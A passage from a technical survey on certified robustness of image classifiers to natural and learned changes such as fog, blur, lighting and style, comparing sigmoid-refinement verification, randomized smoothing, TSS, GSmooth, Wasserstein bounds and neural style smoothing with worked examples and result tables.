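The correct output is known for every training picture, so the loss, unlike CycleGAN's losses, penalises a decoder that turns a lorry into a bus. Wong and Kolter also prove that if the training loss is low enough, S(x) contains a close match for the real changed picture. The proof does not rule out other pictures in S(x), so some may be ones that no real change would produce. S(x) may also leave out the original photograph.

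They trained one such generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 12 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow and several kinds of blur. The average error of the closest match was 0.005. If this is a squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07, more than twice the 8/255 often used as the limit for bounded noise.

### Verifying through a sigmoid

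Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, joined a generator of this kind to a classifier and tried to prove that the label is right for every code up to the limit r. This was difficult because the generator's last layer passes each pixel value v through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−v). A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 sigmoids. Exact verifiers for piecewise linear networks cannot handle these, or the hyperbolic tangent in CycleGAN's translator. Existing methods enclosed each sigmoid between straight lines, but could not tighten the enclosure if the proof failed.

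Wu and colleagues improve it only where necessary:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run a verifier for piecewise linear networks.
2. If the verifier finds a proof, stop, since the proof also holds for the true sigmoids.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, compare its pixel values with the true sigmoids. If they match, the classifier really does fail.
4. If they don't match, add bounds made of two straight pieces that touch the curve and exclude the false counterexample. Then run the verifier again.

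Suppose v runs from 0 to 4, so the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.982. A straight line between the endpoints passes through 0.741 at v = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881. The verifier could therefore return a false counterexample with a pixel value of 0.75 at v = 2. Replacing the line with two straight segments that meet at 0.881 rules out this counterexample.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

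| Collection and change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Each change has its own generator and its own scale for r, so the rows are not directly comparable. The limits are also small. Even r = 0.5 covers at most 38 per cent of the pictures that the generator makes from random codes, and less if the code has more than one number.

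Refinement raised the largest limit that the verifier could certify by only about 5 to 13 per cent. In one fog experiment, the average time rose from 34 to 141 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also compared classifiers trained in different ways. Two had almost the same accuracy on generated pictures of slanted digits (78.7 and 79.5 per cent), but the method certified 37.0 per cent of images for the first and 73.8 per cent for the second at r = 0.1. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Some of the gap could instead come from proofs that ran out of time. Training on the generator's own pictures gave the best result, 86.6 per cent.

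The method works only for classifiers smaller than ResNet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats this limit in its 2025 account of the same work.

### A vote over random changes

Randomized smoothing works with much larger classifiers because it uses only their outputs. A program makes many randomly changed copies of an image, runs h on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, not to h alone.

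Suppose the program changes the brightness of each copy by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.2. Over all possible random changes, h answers "lorry" 90 per cent of the time and "bus" 10 per cent. If the picture itself becomes brighter by 0.1, the random changes are now centred on 0.1 instead of 0, but the two bell curves overlap heavily. In the worst case, all the "bus" answers come from the brightest copies, those more than 0.256 above the original. Even then, "bus" cannot draw level until the picture becomes brighter by 0.256. In general, the vote keeps its label for every change smaller than

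R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the winner's share, p_B is the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9, it is 1.28.

The guarantee holds only with high probability because the program estimates the shares from a sample. It typically classifies 10,000 copies or more and calculates a lower limit for p_A that has a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high. If the limit is correct, the label is the same for every change up to R, so the 0.1 per cent is the risk of a wrong certificate, not the share of changes that may fail. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is only 0.9993, so R cannot exceed about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises this maximum but makes the copies harder to classify.

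### Changes that add up

The brightness example works because brightening a picture by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) calls a change resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other setting. Contrast and Gaussian blur are also resolvable. Rotation is not quite resolvable, because rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees interpolates the pixels twice, which gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

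For rotation, Li and colleagues add random noise to the pixels instead of rotating the copies at random. They run the vote at many closely spaced angles and calculate how much the image can change between them. If that change is always smaller than the vote's certified radius, the certificate covers every angle in between.

They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images that the vote provably classifies correctly, then the accuracy of the vote and of an ordinary network when an attacker searches for the worst setting.

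| Change | Vote, certified | Vote, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The vote is both provably and measurably better than the ordinary network for brightness, but the ordinary network did better under scaling attacks. Using the vote for scaling would therefore mean giving up accuracy to get a proof.

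Translated rain is not resolvable either, because translating a picture to light rain twice need not give the same result as translating it once to heavier rain. But the method for rotation could cover blends of a photograph and its translation, although Li and colleagues did not try this. The distance between the blends at two strengths is the difference in strength times ‖G(x) − x‖₂. If translation changes pixel values by 0.2 (root mean square), the path from the photograph to its full translation is about 78 long for a picture of this size. With a certified radius of 0.5, votes at about 80 strengths would cover it. This would give a high-probability certificate for blended rain on an ImageNet-sized classifier, but the same doubts would remain about whether a blend resembles light rain.

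### Voting with learned changes

Wong and Kolter apply the vote to their generator's codes. With σ = 3.19, they certified 39.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images up to r = 3.9, and none up to 10.2. (The 86.7 per cent they report for r = 2.7 is the same as the accuracy on unchanged images and may be a copying error.) A limit of 3.9 includes most of the out-of-focus blur and JPEG compression, but fog, frost and snow all lie beyond 5. These certificates therefore cover none of the weather changes the generator learned.

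A second experiment used photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. The task was to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic, in pictures of 125 by 187 pixels. The vote labelled 30.7 per cent of pixels correctly under changed lighting, and its certified accuracy was 12.4 per cent for a limit that covers half the lighting changes. These figures are low, but the lighting changes were real and recorded by a camera, whereas computer programs produced the fog and blur in the other experiments.

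The guarantee also doesn't fully cover a classifier in use. It compares votes centred on different codes for the same original photograph, but a camera provides only the changed picture, so the vote must be taken by changing that picture again. The two votes are guaranteed to agree only if successive changes add together, as brightness changes do, and the generator's training doesn't ensure this.

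To address this problem, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a surrogate, an image-to-image network that imitates a change such as zoom blur. One part of the surrogate encodes the strength of the change, another encodes the image, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the changed image. The training pairs are easy to make because a program for the change already exists, even though the change has no convenient formula.

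The vote uses random strengths, with standard deviation σ₁, and also adds random noise inside the surrogate, with standard deviation σ₂. The main theorem says that if one label has a clear enough lead, the vote keeps that label for every strength up to

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M)

where M is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²) over the permitted strengths, and d measures how far the change is from adding up neatly. If d is always 0, this is the ordinary formula. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.2 and a largest d of 0.3, M is 2.5. For vote shares of 90 and 10 per cent, R then falls from 0.64 to 0.51.

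The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for changes that none of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify.

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 |
| Zoom blur | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Pixelation | 87.1 | 45.3 | 30.2 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks using out-of-focus blur reduced the vote's accuracy to 25.5 per cent, compared with the certified 25.0, so the bound is tight. For rotation, where TSS can use the known geometry, GSmooth certified 65.6 per cent and TSS 70.6. Hao and colleagues use snow to illustrate the problem, but their certified results include no weather effects.

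Two steps in the calculation are less secure than the theorem. Hao and colleagues find M by numerical search, and if the search misses the maximum, R is too large. They also reduce R to allow for the surrogate's errors. This requires a limit on the error for every image and strength, but testing the surrogate measures its error only on a sample.

### Guaranteeing average accuracy

Weather does not affect all pictures equally. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, therefore limit the average change over a whole collection instead of the change to each picture. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that turns one collection into the other. If this distance is at most w, the accuracy of a classifier that randomly changes each input can fall by no more than

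erf(w / (2√2 σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the random changes and erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. For w = 0.2σ, the accuracy can fall by at most 8 percentage points. The bound is the same whether every picture changes by 0.2σ or half of them change by 0.4σ and the rest stay as they were.

The classifier needs only one random copy of each picture, so this method takes much less computation than a vote over thousands of copies. Kumar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with shifts in colour, hue, and brightness and saturation. For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the accuracy they measured for an ordinary network.

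An average can hide the failures that matter most, since a fall of 8 points could include errors on every picture of a cyclist. The method also requires changes whose settings add up, which excludes translated rain. The distance is infinite if a label is more common in one collection than in the other. For example, if a network must detect whether a pedestrian is present, and pedestrians are rarer in the rainy pictures than in the clear ones, the bound guarantees nothing about its accuracy in rain.

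### Voting over styles

Mehra, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization*, classify pictures in unfamiliar styles by vote. They use AdaIN, a fast style-transfer method, to give the incoming picture the styles of randomly chosen training images, then classify each version. If the most common label's share of the votes is below a threshold, the system gives no answer and can refer the picture to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, 11 votes out of 15 would not be enough.

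The method needs no matched pairs, but it does not provide a certificate, which Mehra and colleagues say is not their goal. With randomized smoothing, a tester can calculate how the vote changes when a picture becomes brighter, because the distance the bell curve moves is known. No such calculation exists for a new painting style. Agreement among the versions does support a weaker statistical claim. If 100 styles chosen at random from a collection all give the same label for a picture, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of the styles in that collection would give that label for that picture.

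The classifier also has to work on images restyled by AdaIN. Existing classifiers had relatively low accuracy even on images where the vote produced an answer, so Mehra and colleagues added restyled images to the training data.

### Text prompts and newer generators

For models that relate images to language, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the image change with text prompts. A formula then gives the range of the change over which the model's prediction stays the same. For fog, this avoids collecting foggy photographs and training a generator on them, but the certificate depends on how well the model's representation of the word "fog" matches real fog.

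None of the methods above generate the changes with diffusion or flow models. These models usually run a large network many times to make one picture, so exact verification would be difficult. Voting requires only samples from the generator, so the size of the network is less of an obstacle, but a proof would still have to relate the vote on a snowy picture to the vote on the clear one.

The table compares the methods, with GCert for reference. The image sizes are the largest in the certification experiments, in pixels.

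| Method | Data for learning the change | Guarantee | Certainty | Largest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCert | Unpaired, for styles | Each image | Deterministic | 256×128 |
| Learned set with a vote | Paired | Each image | High probability | 125×187 |
| Learned set with sigmoid refinement | Paired | Each image | Deterministic | 32×32 |
| TSS | None, uses formulas | Each image | High probability | 224×224 |
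| GSmooth | Paired, made by a program | Each image | High probability | 32×32 |
| Wasserstein bound | None, uses formulas | Average accuracy | High probability | 32×32 |
| Neural style smoothing | Unpaired | None | None | – |
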